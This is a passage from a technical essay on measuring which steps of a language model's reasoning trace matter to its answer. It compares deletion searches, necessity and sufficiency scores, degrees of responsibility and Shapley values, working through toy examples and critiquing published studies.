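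Chowdhury and Manocha also gave the sets found with one model to models from other families. These models reached the original answer in 85% of cases, compared with 88% when given the full traces and 64% when given random sets of the same length. The kept steps therefore contain more of the useful content than random ones do, but this doesn't show that different models need the same steps. Almost any model could get the answer from a set that includes a sentence stating it, and a model that can solve the problem alone needs no steps. Testing the other models with an empty trace would show how many of the 85% they could have answered without help.

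### Three deletion orders on the same traces

Nikankin and colleagues addressed both issues before they began deleting, by keeping only problems that the model usually failed without reasoning and removing steps that gave away the answer. They used MATH-500 and HARP, a larger set of competition problems, and dropped any trace that no longer worked after the removal. These filters excluded many traces. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, started with 5,280 HARP prompts. It finished its reasoning on 4,726 of them, needed that reasoning on 4,360 and got 3,578 right, and 2,430 of the traces still worked without their answer-stating steps. For R1-Distill-7B, only 938 of 4,886 were left. The results therefore describe traces whose working is informative enough that the model doesn't need a stated answer, and such traces may not be typical.

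They also cut each trace at the earliest point where the steps so far were sufficient. This removes later checks and alternative solutions, including many of the backups that make the order matter. But it keeps whichever route the model finished first, even if a later one was shorter. If the theatre trace had begun with C, D and E, the cut would have come after E, and the search could never have found {A, B}.

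A set of steps had to lead to the correct answer in at least four of five samples, and the model had to assign the shortened text a reasonably high probability as a continuation of the question. The second requirement excludes sets that the model would be very unlikely to write, such as a bare statement of the answer to a hard problem.

Nikankin and colleagues then tried deleting steps in three orders. The first was random. For the second, they asked Gemini-2.5-Pro to discard the steps that didn't contribute and rank the rest by importance. For the third, they calculated how strongly the probability of each later step responded to small changes in the model's representation of each earlier one. They discarded steps with little direct or indirect influence on the end of the trace, then tried deleting the rest from least to most influential. The table shows the average size of the final set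 on HARP, as a percentage of the steps before the cut.

| Model | Random order | Gemini's ranking | Ranking from internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.2% | 31.7% | 23.0% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 29.7% | 41.0% | 26.4% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 29.2% | 41.4% | 27.0% |
| R1-Distill-14B | 32.1% | 40.7% | 28.1% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 24.1% | 35.3% | 26.3% |

The average size of the set depends on the order of removal, so the problem in the theatre example also affects real traces. If every trace had just one irreducible set and the tests were reliable, all three orders would find it. The ranking from internals gave smaller sets than the random order in nine of ten combinations of model and benchmark, all except OLMo-3 on HARP, by 1.7 to 4.0 percentage points. Gemini's ranking gave larger sets than the random order in every combination, by 5.4 to 12.3 points. One possible reason is that random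 deletion tends to break the longer of two routes, as in the theatre example, while a judge looking for a complete explanation may keep it intact.

Some of these sets are probably too small. A set that leads to the correct answer only half the time has a 19% chance of doing so in at least four of five samples, and the search tests many sets.

Nikankin and colleagues found that intervening on a single step rarely changed the answer. They also measured how far each intervention shifted the model's activations on later steps. Deleting a step or replacing it with filler usually shifted them more than paraphrasing it did, but the size of the shift didn't correspond to any recognisable type of step. The rarity of changed answers is compatible with the small final sets. In the theatre trace, too, deleting any single step has no effect, but no more than three of the five steps can be deleted together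 without changing the answer.

The order of deletion also affects what a researcher can learn from the labels. Nikankin and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to predict whether a step would be in the final set or among the steps discarded at the start, leaving out the steps in between. The probes were right about 80% of the time, using only activations from that step and earlier ones, before the model had written anything that relied on the step. Gemini, working from the text, was right at most 60% of the time, even when it could read the whole trace.

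These labels came from the ranking based on internals, so the probes might just have learned to reproduce that ranking. Nikankin and colleagues therefore trained new probes on labels from the random order, and these were right 80% to 83% of the time on HARP. This accuracy also limits how many of the labels can be arbitrary. If two steps do the same job and a random order decides which one survives, a probe can guess correctly only half the time, so with an accuracy of 80%, at most 40% of the labels can be arbitrary in this way. The true limit may be a little higher, because they reported each probe's best accuracy during training. Still, most of the labels seem to reflect something about the step itself.

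### Deleting single tokens

Singh and Hakkani-Tür (2026), in *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?*, applied greedy deletion to individual tokens. In each round, they removed the token whose loss left the highest likelihood, and they stopped when the trace reached a chosen length. This produces a ranking of the tokens and makes no guarantee that the remaining text is sufficient. They tried two definitions of likelihood. With Q for the question, R for the remaining reasoning and A for the answer, these were

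answer-only: log P(A | Q, R)

joint: log P(R, A | Q).

The answer-only objective allows any deletion that keeps the answer probable, even if the remaining text is unreadable. The joint objective also counts how probable the remaining text is. Deleting an unlikely token can raise the joint likelihood because its low probability no longer counts. A token therefore tends to remain if it makes later text easier to predict. As a result, the two objectives can rank the same token differently, even with the same trace and model.

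Singh and Hakkani-Tür compared the objectives by training weaker models on the shortened traces. Traces shortened with the joint objective produced more accurate students than those shortened with the answer-only objective. They also did better than traces of the same length from four other pruning methods, including one that used importance labels from GPT-4. This shows that the remaining tokens are useful for teaching, but it does not show that the original model needed them for its answer.

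They also tested whether importance changes as the text shrinks. At each stage, they used an earlier ranking to predict which tokens would be deleted next. Rankings recalculated shortly before the deletion predicted it better than rankings from the full trace did, especially at intermediate lengths. We would expect this if tokens back each other up, since deleting one makes its backup more important, or if they depend on each other, since deleting one can make the other useless.

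Recalculating likelihoods after each deletion takes a lot of compute. Cutting a 250-token trace to 70% of its length requires about 16,000 evaluations, and processing 8,000 traces took around 20 hours on eight H100 GPUs. An approximation may be good enough for compressing text, since a small network could predict the likelihood after each deletion from the model's attention patterns alone, with a correlation of 0.88.

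### Running the search in many orders

A single search returns one irreducible set and doesn't show whether others exist. The simplest remedy is to repeat the search in many random orders and compare the sets. If sufficiency is roughly monotone, each order needs one pass, so ten orders on a trace of 144 sentences take 1,440 checks. A single search that looks for the least harmful deletion at each step may need 10,440.

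Two useful summaries of the sets are their intersection (the steps found in all of them) and their union (the steps found in at least one). *Complexity of Faceted Explanations in Propositional Abduction* (2025) calls members of the intersection necessary and members of the union relevant. *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) applies the same distinction to classifiers, for example to find out whether any explanation of a decision could include a sensitive feature.

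| Trace | Irreducible sets | Intersection | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker | {A, C}, {B, C} | C | A, B, C |
| Theatre | {A, B}, {C, D, E} | none | A, B, C, D, E |

In the baker's trace, this separates the backup steps A and B from the irrelevant step D, which is in neither set. The new information is in the union, because under monotonicity the intersection contains exactly the steps whose deletion alone changes the answer, which leave-one-out already finds.

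Ten orders are often enough, even when a trace has many irreducible sets. If a trace states each of ten necessary facts twice, it has 1,024 irreducible sets, but each copy of a fact survives in half of all orders. The chance that ten random orders miss at least one of the 20 copies is about 2%. Long backup routes are harder to find. If one step could replace a route of nine, the long route survives only when that step comes before all nine in the order, and ten random orders have a 35% chance of missing it.

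Unreliable tests are a more serious problem here, because every extra order can only enlarge the union and shrink the intersection. One chance failure can put an irrelevant step in the union, and one chance pass can remove a necessary step from the intersection. Repeating the tests and reporting how often each step survives helps. Those frequencies can also mislead, since in the theatre trace A and B would survive in 60% of orders and C, D and E in 40%, purely because the second count has more steps.

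## Necessity, sufficiency and responsibility

Greedy deletion looks for a sufficient set of steps. A researcher can also look for a jointly necessary set, which is one whose steps, when deleted together, make the model fail. Let N be the full trace, and let v(S) be 1 if the model succeeds with only the steps in S and 0 if it fails. Then S is sufficient if v(S) = 1 and jointly necessary if v(N without S) = 0.

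Both definitions also apply to a single step. In the four-step baker's trace, C (the instruction to subtract) is necessary, and no step is sufficient alone. Once we add E, which states that 36 − 5 = 31, E is sufficient alone and no step is necessary.

### Sets that preserve the answer and sets that break it

The four-step trace has two minimal sufficient sets, {A, C} and {B, C}, which are the irreducible sets that greedy deletion can return. It also has two minimal jointly necessary sets, {C} and {A, B}. A sufficient or jointly necessary set is minimal if removing any step from it makes it lose that property.

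If adding steps never makes a sufficient set insufficient, we can work out which deletions break the answer from the minimal sufficient sets, and vice versa. A deletion breaks the answer only if it removes at least one step from every minimal sufficient set, because otherwise the reader can still use a set that remains complete. Deleting C removes a step from both {A, C} and {B, C}, as does deleting A and B together. Deleting only A or only B leaves one of the sets complete.

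Conversely, the steps we keep preserve the answer only if they include at least one step from every jointly necessary set, because otherwise we have deleted an entire set. If those sets are {C} and {A, B}, we need C and either A or B. Mathematicians say that two sets "hit" each other if they share a member, so the minimal sufficient sets are the minimal sets that hit every jointly necessary set, and vice versa.

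| Trace | Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal jointly necessary sets |
|---|---|---|
| Baker, four steps | {A, C}, {B, C} | {C}, {A, B} |
| Baker, with E | {E}, {A, C}, {B, C} | {C, E}, {A, B, E} |
| Theatre | {A, B}, {C, D, E} | {A, C}, {A, D}, {A, E}, {B, C}, {B, D}, {B, E} |

This gives us a way to check whether a search has found every irreducible set. Suppose a greedy search on the four-step trace has returned only {A, C}. If that were the only irreducible set, deleting A would break the answer. We delete A, the reader still gets 31, and a new search among the remaining steps finds {B, C}. If there are no more sets, deleting either C alone or A and B together will break the answer. Both deletions do, so the list is complete.

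A list of a trace's jointly necessary sets can also be much shorter than a list of its irreducible sets. The trace that states each of ten necessary facts twice has 1,024 irreducible sets but only ten jointly necessary sets, one for each pair of copies.

Researchers used both ideas to explain classifiers before applying them to written reasoning. In 2019, Carter and colleagues introduced sufficient input subsets, which are minimal sets of input features (such as the words of a review) that produce the same decision when everything else is masked. Their method finds one subset by backward deletion, sets it aside, and searches the remaining features for another. It would find both ways of counting the seats in the theatre trace, but only one route in the baker's trace, because the two routes there share C.

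ERASER, a benchmark that DeYoung and colleagues published in 2020, scores the passages that a system offers as the reasons for its decision. For a chosen set R, its two measures are

comprehensiveness = v(N) − v(N without R)

sufficiency = v(N) − v(R).

A good set has a high comprehensiveness score and, confusingly, a low sufficiency score, because sufficiency measures what the model loses when it is given only R. The set {A, C} has the best possible scores, 1 for comprehensiveness and 0 for sufficiency. Those scores are fair for the set as a whole, but they don't show that A was needed, because B could have replaced it.

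### Pearl's probabilities

The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined graded versions of necessity and sufficiency. Let X be 1 if a step is present and Y be 1 if the model reaches the answer. Y₁ is the result the model would get with the step, and Y₀ is the result it would get without it. The probabilities of necessity (PN), of sufficiency (PS), and of both together (PNS) are

PN = P(Y₀ = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1)

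PS = P(Y₁ = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0)

PNS = P(Y₁ = 1 and Y₀ = 0).

PN is the chance that the model would have failed without the step, given that the step was present and the model succeeded. PS is the chance that adding the step would have made the model succeed, given that the step was absent and the model failed.

These probabilities require something that varies from case to case, so suppose we toss a coin for each step of the baker's trace to decide whether to keep or delete it.

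| Step | PN | PS | PNS |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| B | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| C | 1 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A now scores above D, because B is missing half the time and A is then needed. If we always kept the other steps, the PN of A would drop to 0, and its PS would be undefined because the reader would never fail. A researcher who reports one of these probabilities therefore has to say which cases it covers.

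In *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) apply sufficiency to the whole trace and necessity to each step. They count a trace as sufficient if it leads to the correct answer. For such a trace, they show that the PNS of a step is 1 minus the chance of a correct answer after the step is replaced. Sufficiency therefore only determines which traces to score, and the scores measure necessity. Zhao and colleagues similarly criticize the method for always leaving the earlier steps unchanged.

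To estimate the score, Yu and colleagues go through the trace in written order. They replace a step, have a model write several continuations, and have another model judge each one for coherence and correctness. They keep the step if enough of the continuations fail. The new text must differ in meaning from the original step and everything after it, so the model can't restore what they removed. The model can still find a route that isn't in the original trace, and the step then gets a low score even if the original answer depended on it.

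The table shows results for two set-ups. Qwen-2.5-72B wrote its own continuations, while DeepSeek-V3 wrote them for DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | Benchmark | Average steps, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | GSM8K | 8.1, 2.0 | 90.0%, 97.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | MATH-500 | 9.2, 5.1 | 82.6%, 87.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | AIME | 12.5, 12.3 | 16.7%, 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GSM8K | 6.7, 3.2 | 99.0%, 99.9% |
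| DeepSeek-R1 | MATH-500 | 29.7, 6.1 | 93.2%, 97.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | AIME | 157.8, 68.3 | 79.2%, 92.6% |

The traces became shorter, but pruning can't explain why accuracy went up. The published algorithm prunes only traces that already lead to the correct answer, and deleting steps from those can't add correct answers. The gains may come from new attempts at the failed problems or from text the second model wrote.

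Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned small models on 1,229 traces, either pruned or unpruned. On MATH-500, DeepScaleR-1.5B was more accurate after training on the pruned traces than on the unpruned ones (91.7% against 82.8%), but R1-Distill-1.5B was less accurate (78.2% against 81.6%). Both models wrote shorter traces after training on the pruned versions. We can't tell how much the choice of steps mattered without a comparison with randomly pruned traces.

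### Causes under a contingency

The but-for test misses A and B because each can replace the other. In 2001, Pearl and Joseph Halpern, also a computer scientist, proposed a definition of causation that allows for this. It lets us make another change to the situation, called a contingency, before applying the but-for test. If we delete B from the baker's trace, the answer depends on A, so A is a cause under that contingency. The definition limits which contingencies count. For example, the outcome must still occur under the contingency if the candidate cause stays in place.

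Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn this into a number. If *k* is the smallest number of other changes we have to make before the outcome depends on a cause, its degree of responsibility is

1 / (1 + *k*).

Anything that isn't a cause has a degree of responsibility of 0. The main example is an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, each supporter has a degree of 1, because any one of them could have changed the result by switching. If the candidate wins 11–0, five supporters would have to switch before another's vote became decisive, so each has a degree of 1/6.

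If adding steps to a trace never does harm, a step's degree of responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal jointly necessary set that contains the step.

| Step | Degree, four-step trace | Degree with E added | Leave-one-out score with E added |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 3 × 12 = 36 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 |
| B: 12 + 12 + 12 = 36 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 |
| C: subtract the 5 burnt rolls | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
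| D: this is a simple problem | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E: 36 − 5 = 31 | – | 1/2 | 0 |

The degree of responsibility separates redundant steps from irrelevant ones, which leave-one-out can't do. Unlike the coefficients of an additive regression, it also separates steps that can replace each other from steps that are needed together. Suppose we always keep step C. Steps A and B then each have a degree of 1/2 when either is enough for the reader, and 1 when the reader needs both.

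Chockler and Halpern suggest using the degree of responsibility to measure how well a system tolerates faults. If no part has a degree above 1/3, the system can survive the loss of any two parts. For a trace, a researcher could use this to work out how many steps are safe to delete at once, whichever steps they are.

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) later tightened the definition. A contingency may now only keep variables at their actual values, so we can't delete B to test A. A and B together form one cause, while C is a cause by itself. For deletions from a trace, the causes under this version are exactly the minimal jointly necessary sets.

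### Objections to the degree of responsibility

The degree of responsibility depends only on the size of the smallest set of changes, not on how many such sets there are. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) gives an example with three players, where the responsible groups are {1, 3} and {2, 3}. All three players get 1/2, although player 3 belongs to both groups. The same thing happens in a trace if one step states the answer and two others derive it together. All three steps have the same degree, although only the step that states the answer is enough alone.

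*From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) describes how this objection led researchers to use the Shapley value, a step's average contribution over all the orders in which the steps could be added. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the Shapley value to divide responsibility among agents whose actions have uncertain results.

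Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, calls the degree of responsibility "admittedly a naive definition". There is no strong reason to prefer 1/(1 + *k*) to, say, 1/2ᵏ, which would give each voter in the 11–0 election 1/32 instead of 1/6. Both formulas rank the steps the same way, so the ranking is more meaningful than the numbers.

Halpern also shows that the result depends on how we divide the situation into parts. Suppose one voter controls 8 votes, another controls 3, and both support the winner. If each must cast all their votes together, only the first voter is a cause. If they can split their votes, the second voter has a degree of 1/2, even if they control only one vote and the first controls 1,000. Traces have the same problem. If a researcher divides the baker's trace by paragraph, and A and B are in the same paragraph, that paragraph has a degree of 1, although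 each sentence in it has a degree of 1/2.

Whether something counts as a cause can also depend on which changes we allow. In a variant of the poisoning case, Dyrkolbotn has Jane give Bob half a lethal dose while Julie gives him a full one. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, Jane is not a cause of the death if Julie could have given him nothing, but she is part of the cause if Julie's only alternative was to give half a dose. Dyrkolbotn sees no reason why Jane's status should depend on Julie's options. By the same logic, a researcher who deletes a step and one who only weakens it could disagree about whether a different step was a cause.

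The degree of responsibility also doesn't show which of two redundant steps the model used. When Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives, Chockler and Halpern can give Billy a degree of 0, but only by adding variables for whose rock hit. If they record only who threw, Suzy and Billy both get 1/2. Deleting steps from a trace provides no such variables, so A and B each get 1/2 even if the model never used B.

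There is some evidence that the formula matches how people assign responsibility. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which the formula predicted people's judgments about members of a group better than a simple but-for rule did. Halpern cites later work suggesting that people also consider how many ways someone's action could become decisive. But these experiments are about human judgments of blame, and a language model may not use its reasoning steps in a way that matches those judgments.

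Calculating the degree also takes a lot of computation. In a trace of 144 sentences, finding every step with a degree of at least 1/2 could take 144 single deletions and 10,296 pair deletions. Lowering the threshold to 1/3 would add 487,344 triple deletions.

### Scoring steps from earlier context

Zhao and colleagues avoid this search by testing each step in only two contexts. Their True-Thinking Score (TTS) combines the two tests they applied to a model's checks of its own work, one with the earlier steps intact (*c*) and one with the numbers in them changed by up to 3 (*c*′). In each context they compare the original step *s* with an altered version, *s*′, or delete the step if it contains no numbers. They ask for the answer immediately after the step and record the probability of the one that the model gave after its full trace. The score is

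TTS(*s*) = ½ ( |p(*c*, *s*) − p(*c*, *s*′)| + |p(*c*′, *s*) − p(*c*′, *s*′)| ),

where p is the probability of the model's original answer. The first difference measures necessity, since it shows whether the step matters when its support is intact. The second measures sufficiency, since it shows whether the step can lead the model to the answer when its support is damaged. Both are absolute values, so a step that misleads the model can score as highly as one that helps it.

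Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it has little effect on the answer. On the MATH benchmark, nearly 60% of the steps from Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less for this effect, compared with about 35% from Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% from Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of these low-scoring steps were calculations. A few steps had most of the influence. In AIME traces from R1-Distill-7B, the average score was about 0.03, and only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3.

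Applying the method to the baker's trace shows what a low score means. We assume that the reader can't use an altered step at all, and we leave out D, which always scores 0.

| Order of writing | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| C, A, B | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

In the order A, B, C, the reader can't answer after A or B because neither step shows that it must subtract, so changing either step has no effect. C completes the solution, so its necessity is 1. Its sufficiency is 0 because it is useless without a total, which makes its average score 1/2. If the model writes C first, the first calculation of the total completes the solution and gets the credit. C then scores 0, although the reader can't reach the answer without it.

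With this reader, a step scores above 0 only if it completes a solution or gives the answer by itself. In a chain of ten necessary steps, the first nine would score 0. This may partly explain why Zhao and colleagues found so many low scores, and why later steps scored higher on average. Real models can sometimes fill gaps, so an early step may raise the probability of the answer a little before the solution is complete. Even so, a low score doesn't show that the model never used the step, because the model may have used it to write a later one.

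In one of their examples, a trace simplifies a trigonometric expression to cot *x* and then checks the result. The check has almost no effect whether the earlier steps are intact or altered, so it counts as decorative. But the method alters only numbers, and "cot *x*" contains none, so the answer is still available to the model in the altered steps. The test therefore can't show whether the check would have worked as a backup.

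There is better evidence that high scores are meaningful. Zhao and colleagues took the average internal activations of steps that scored at least 0.9 and subtracted the average for steps that scored 0. They then added this difference to the activations of altered steps that the model had been ignoring. On MATH, at the most effective layer of R1-Distill-7B, this led the model to a wrong answer in 50% of cases, compared with 2% for a random change of the same size. The effect was weaker when they chose the high-scoring steps by necessity alone (in one comparison, 10% instead of 38%), so sufficiency seems to add useful information. But high-scoring steps often complete or state the answer, and the difference may partly reflect that.

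Zhao and colleagues describe the score as a probe that may miss some causal pathways. The score also works for shortening traces. After fine-tuning on pruned traces, Nemotron3-Nano-30B used 488 tokens per MATH problem instead of 732, with accuracy unchanged at 88%. This is a reduction of one third, though they call it 66%.

### When sufficiency lowers the score

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, treat sufficiency in the opposite way. Their Step-Level Reasoning Capacity (SLRC) gives one score to a whole set of traces:

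SLRC = necessity × (1 − sufficiency).

Necessity is the share of steps whose deletion changes the answer, and sufficiency is the share of steps that recover the answer on their own. Basu and Chakraborty regard high sufficiency as a sign that the model isn't working through a chain of steps to reach the answer, since any one step would be enough to recover it.

The four-step baker's trace has a necessity of 1/4 and a sufficiency of 0, so its SLRC is 0.25. Adding E reduces this to 0 because no single step is necessary any more, and SLRC treats that as evidence of decoration. Under Zhao and colleagues' method, E would score 1/2 because it gives the answer on its own, which counts as evidence of real reasoning.

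Part of the disagreement comes from what the two measures compare. Zhao and colleagues subtract the model's performance without the step, so a model that already knows the answer gets a sufficiency near 0. Basu and Chakraborty don't subtract anything, and they show the model the original question along with the step. If the model can answer from the question alone, every step looks sufficient. This probably explains GPT-5.4's sufficiency of 98.2% when classifying film reviews as positive or negative.

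They tested 16 models, including these:

| Model | Task | Necessity | Sufficiency | SLRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Film reviews | 88.3% | 1.6% | 0.869 |
| o4-mini | GSM8K | 87.5% | 1.7% | 0.860 |
| R1-Distill-32B | Film reviews | 39.8% | 44.3% | 0.222 |
| R1-Distill-32B | GSM8K | 91.3% | 5.7% | 0.861 |
| GPT-5.4 | Film reviews | 0.1% | 98.2% | 0.000 |
| GPT-5.4 | GSM8K | 8.8% | 80.3% | 0.017 |
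| Kimi-K2.5 | GSM8K | 1.4% | 90.9% | 0.001 |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, such as o4-mini, use their reasoning steps and that most other models don't. But the o4-mini results are hard to believe. The film-review task has only two possible answers, so a model that guessed would match its original answer about half the time. Given the review and one reasoning step, o4-mini matched its original answer only 1.6% of the time. Most likely, most of its replies contained no answer the software could read. If Basu and Chakraborty counted those replies as changed answers, that would also have inflated o4-mini's necessity score.

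The same problem affects their category of "scaffolding", where the trace improves accuracy but no particular step matters. Their main example is Kimi-K2.5 on GSM8K, which got 2% right without a trace and 96% with one. We can't trust the 2%, because Kimi probably wasn't returning readable answers without a trace. In a follow-up with three different prompts, it also got 0% of the film reviews right without one, which is far worse than guessing. If the 2% were reliable, the GSM8K result would be a clear case of steps backing each other up.

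Basu and Chakraborty acknowledge that a model with several routes to the answer would appear decorative even if it used them all. They try to rule this out by arguing that if a model has *k* independent routes, deleting one step disrupts at most 1/*k* of them, so necessity is at most 1/*k*. They conclude that GPT-5.4, whose necessity on film reviews is 0.1%, would need at least 1,000 routes, which they call implausible. But their bound implies at most 1,000 routes, because if necessity is at most 1/*k*, then *k* is at most 1 divided by necessity. GPT-5.4 could have far fewer, since two routes are enough to bring necessity down to 0, as in the theatre trace.

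## Shapley values and interactions between steps

The Shapley value takes every group of deletions into account, while the degree of responsibility depends only on the smallest group that makes a step decisive. Lloyd Shapley introduced the value in 1953 for games in which players earn a payoff together and must divide it. In a reasoning trace, the steps are the players and the payoff is v, the reader's success at reaching the answer.

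Suppose we start with an empty trace and put the steps back one at a time, each in its written position. At some point the reader goes from failing to succeeding, and we credit the step we just added. A step's Shapley value is the share of all orders in which it gets the credit. In the four-step baker's trace, D never makes a difference, so we can leave it out and list the six orders of the other three steps.

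| Order of adding | Step that gets the credit |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | C |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | C |
| B, C, A | C |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | B |

C scores 2/3, A and B score 1/6 each, and D scores 0. Leave-one-out gave A, B and D the same score.

The general formula also works when v takes values between 0 and 1. For a trace of *n* steps,

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with *i*) − v(S) ],

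where the sum runs over every set S of steps that leaves out *i*, and |S| is the number of steps in S. The second bracket is what *i* adds to S. The first is the share of orders in which exactly the steps in S come before *i*. For A, only the sets {C} and {C, D} count, because A adds nothing to any other set. Each has a weight of 1/12, which again gives 1/6.

The Shapley value is the only score with all of these properties:

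- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to the difference between the full trace and the empty one.
- **Symmetry:** two steps that add the same amount to every set get the same score.
- **Null player:** a step that never adds anything scores 0.
- **Additivity:** if v is the sum of two value functions, each step's score is the sum of its scores under the two.

*llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) shows that leave-one-out satisfies symmetry and the null player rule but not efficiency, which requires the scores to add up to the contribution of the whole trace. For example, the leave-one-out scores for the baker's trace with E, which states that 36 − 5 = 31, add up to 0 even though the reader needs the trace.

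| Step | Leave-one-out | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 3 × 12 = 36 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/12 |
| B: 12 + 12 + 12 = 36 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/12 |
| C: subtract the 5 burnt rolls | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| D: this is a simple problem | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E: 36 − 5 = 31 | 0 | 1/2 | 7/12 |

C and E have the same degree of responsibility, but E has a much higher Shapley value because it is enough on its own, while C needs another step.

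### What happens when a model repeats itself

If the trace contains *k* interchangeable versions of A, along with C, then C gets the credit unless it comes before all of them, which happens in 1 of every *k* + 1 orders. In those orders, the first version of A gets the credit, and each version is equally likely to be first. C therefore scores *k*/(*k* + 1), and each version of A scores 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)).

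| Versions of A | Score of each version | All versions together | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1/12 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 10 | 1/110 | 1/11 | 10/11 |

The versions share their credit, as we would expect. More surprisingly, their total falls and C gains what they lose, because the versions need C. If a trace consisted only of E repeated *k* times, each copy would score 1/*k* and the total would stay at 1.

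Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) rely on this equal sharing to train models in *Breaking Winner-Takes-All*. They score whole sampled solutions, not steps, by how much each adds to the variety of correct solutions in a group. They avoid leave-one-out because when several solutions take the same approach, removing any one of them barely reduces the variety, so all of them get low scores. They call this mutual masking. They prove that the Shapley value divides the credit equally among identical correct solutions.

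Whether dilution is a fault depends on what the score is for. If ten people can do the same job and only one person owns the tools, it makes sense for the owner to get most of the payment. But dilution is a fault if the score is meant to measure how much the answer depends on a claim. The reader needs a total and an instruction to subtract, and needs the total just as much when the model writes it ten times. Yet the claim that there are 36 rolls would get a combined score of 1/2, 1/3 or 1/11 if the model stated it once, twice or ten times. A model that stated a false claim ten times could bring the score of each statement below 1%.

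Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues raise the same objection about a model's input features in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020). If one feature exactly copies another, a researcher can count them as two players or as one, and the choice changes every score. In the baker's trace, their equations give C a score of 2/3 if A and B are separate players and 1/2 if they are one. The merged player also scores 1/2, while A and B score 1/6 each when separate, or 1/3 in total. Kumar and colleagues note that two fairness audits of the same model could therefore report different numbers for a sensitive feature.

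Scoring the copies as one group stops the dilution, since the group and C then score 1/2 each however many copies there are. We can also divide the group's half between A and B, giving them 1/4 each. But researchers have to know which steps are copies before scoring them, and they often compute the score to find that out. Some backups also don't copy any single step. E can replace A, B and C together, and in the theatre trace, two steps of one count can replace three steps of the other.

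Grouping steps badly can be worse than not grouping them at all. Suppose the model had written A, C and then B, with a paragraph break before B. If we score by paragraph, the first paragraph gets 1 and B gets 0, so B looks as irrelevant as D.

### Splitting a loss into interactions

A single score per step can't show which steps can stand in for each other. For that, we use the interaction, which is how much worse it is to delete steps together than we would expect from deleting fewer of them. To compute it for a set of steps, we take the loss in v from deleting the whole set and subtract the terms we have already found for the smaller sets inside it.

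| Steps deleted | Loss in v | Already explained by smaller sets | New term |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A, B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A, C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B, C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A, B, C | 1 | 2 | −1 |

Three terms describe the whole trace. C contributes 1 because the reader fails when it is deleted. The pair {A, B} contributes 1 because the reader fails when both are deleted. The triple contributes −1 because deleting all three steps causes only one failure, which the other two terms count twice.

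To get the Shapley values, we divide each term equally among its members. C gets 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, and A and B each get 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. The same method explains the dilution. With *k* versions of A, the pair term becomes a term for all *k* versions, and the negative term covers those versions and C. Each version gets 1/*k* − 1/(*k* + 1) = 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)), and C gets 1 − 1/(*k* + 1).

The sign of a pair's interaction term shows whether either step is enough or both are needed. Suppose we always keep C. If either A or B is enough, deleting one causes no loss and deleting both causes a loss of 1, so the interaction is +1. If the reader needs both, deleting either one causes a loss of 1 and so does deleting both, so the interaction is −1. An additive regression, like the one in AttriCoT, gives A and B the same coefficients in both cases. The signs are reversed if we define interactions by adding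 steps instead of deleting them, so researchers who report an interaction have to say which definition they used.

Testing every pair in a long trace takes thousands of deletions, but the results can show which steps belong together. In the theatre trace, six of the ten pairs break the answer when deleted, and the four harmless pairs are exactly those whose steps belong to the same count. Pair deletions can still miss redundancy. If a trace states the total three times, the reader can still answer without any two of the statements, so only deleting all three reveals that they back each other up. Testing every triple in a long trace takes far more deletions than testing every pair.

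Pair deletions from the full trace also show how two steps interact only when everything else is present. The Shapley interaction index averages the interaction over all the other contexts, much as the Shapley value averages what a single step adds. Researchers usually define it by adding steps:

I(*i*, *j*) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] × [ v(S with both) − v(S with *i*) − v(S with *j*) + v(S) ],

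where S runs over the sets that contain neither step. In the baker's trace, the index is −1/2 for A and B, which replace each other, and +1/2 for A and C, which need each other. The index for A and B isn't −1 because the two steps have no effect on each other when C is missing. An exact calculation needs v for all 2ⁿ sets, as the Shapley value does. A rough estimate from just one random context per pair takes four evaluations for each pair, or about 41,000 for 144 sentences if none of them overlap.

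### Texts that no model would write

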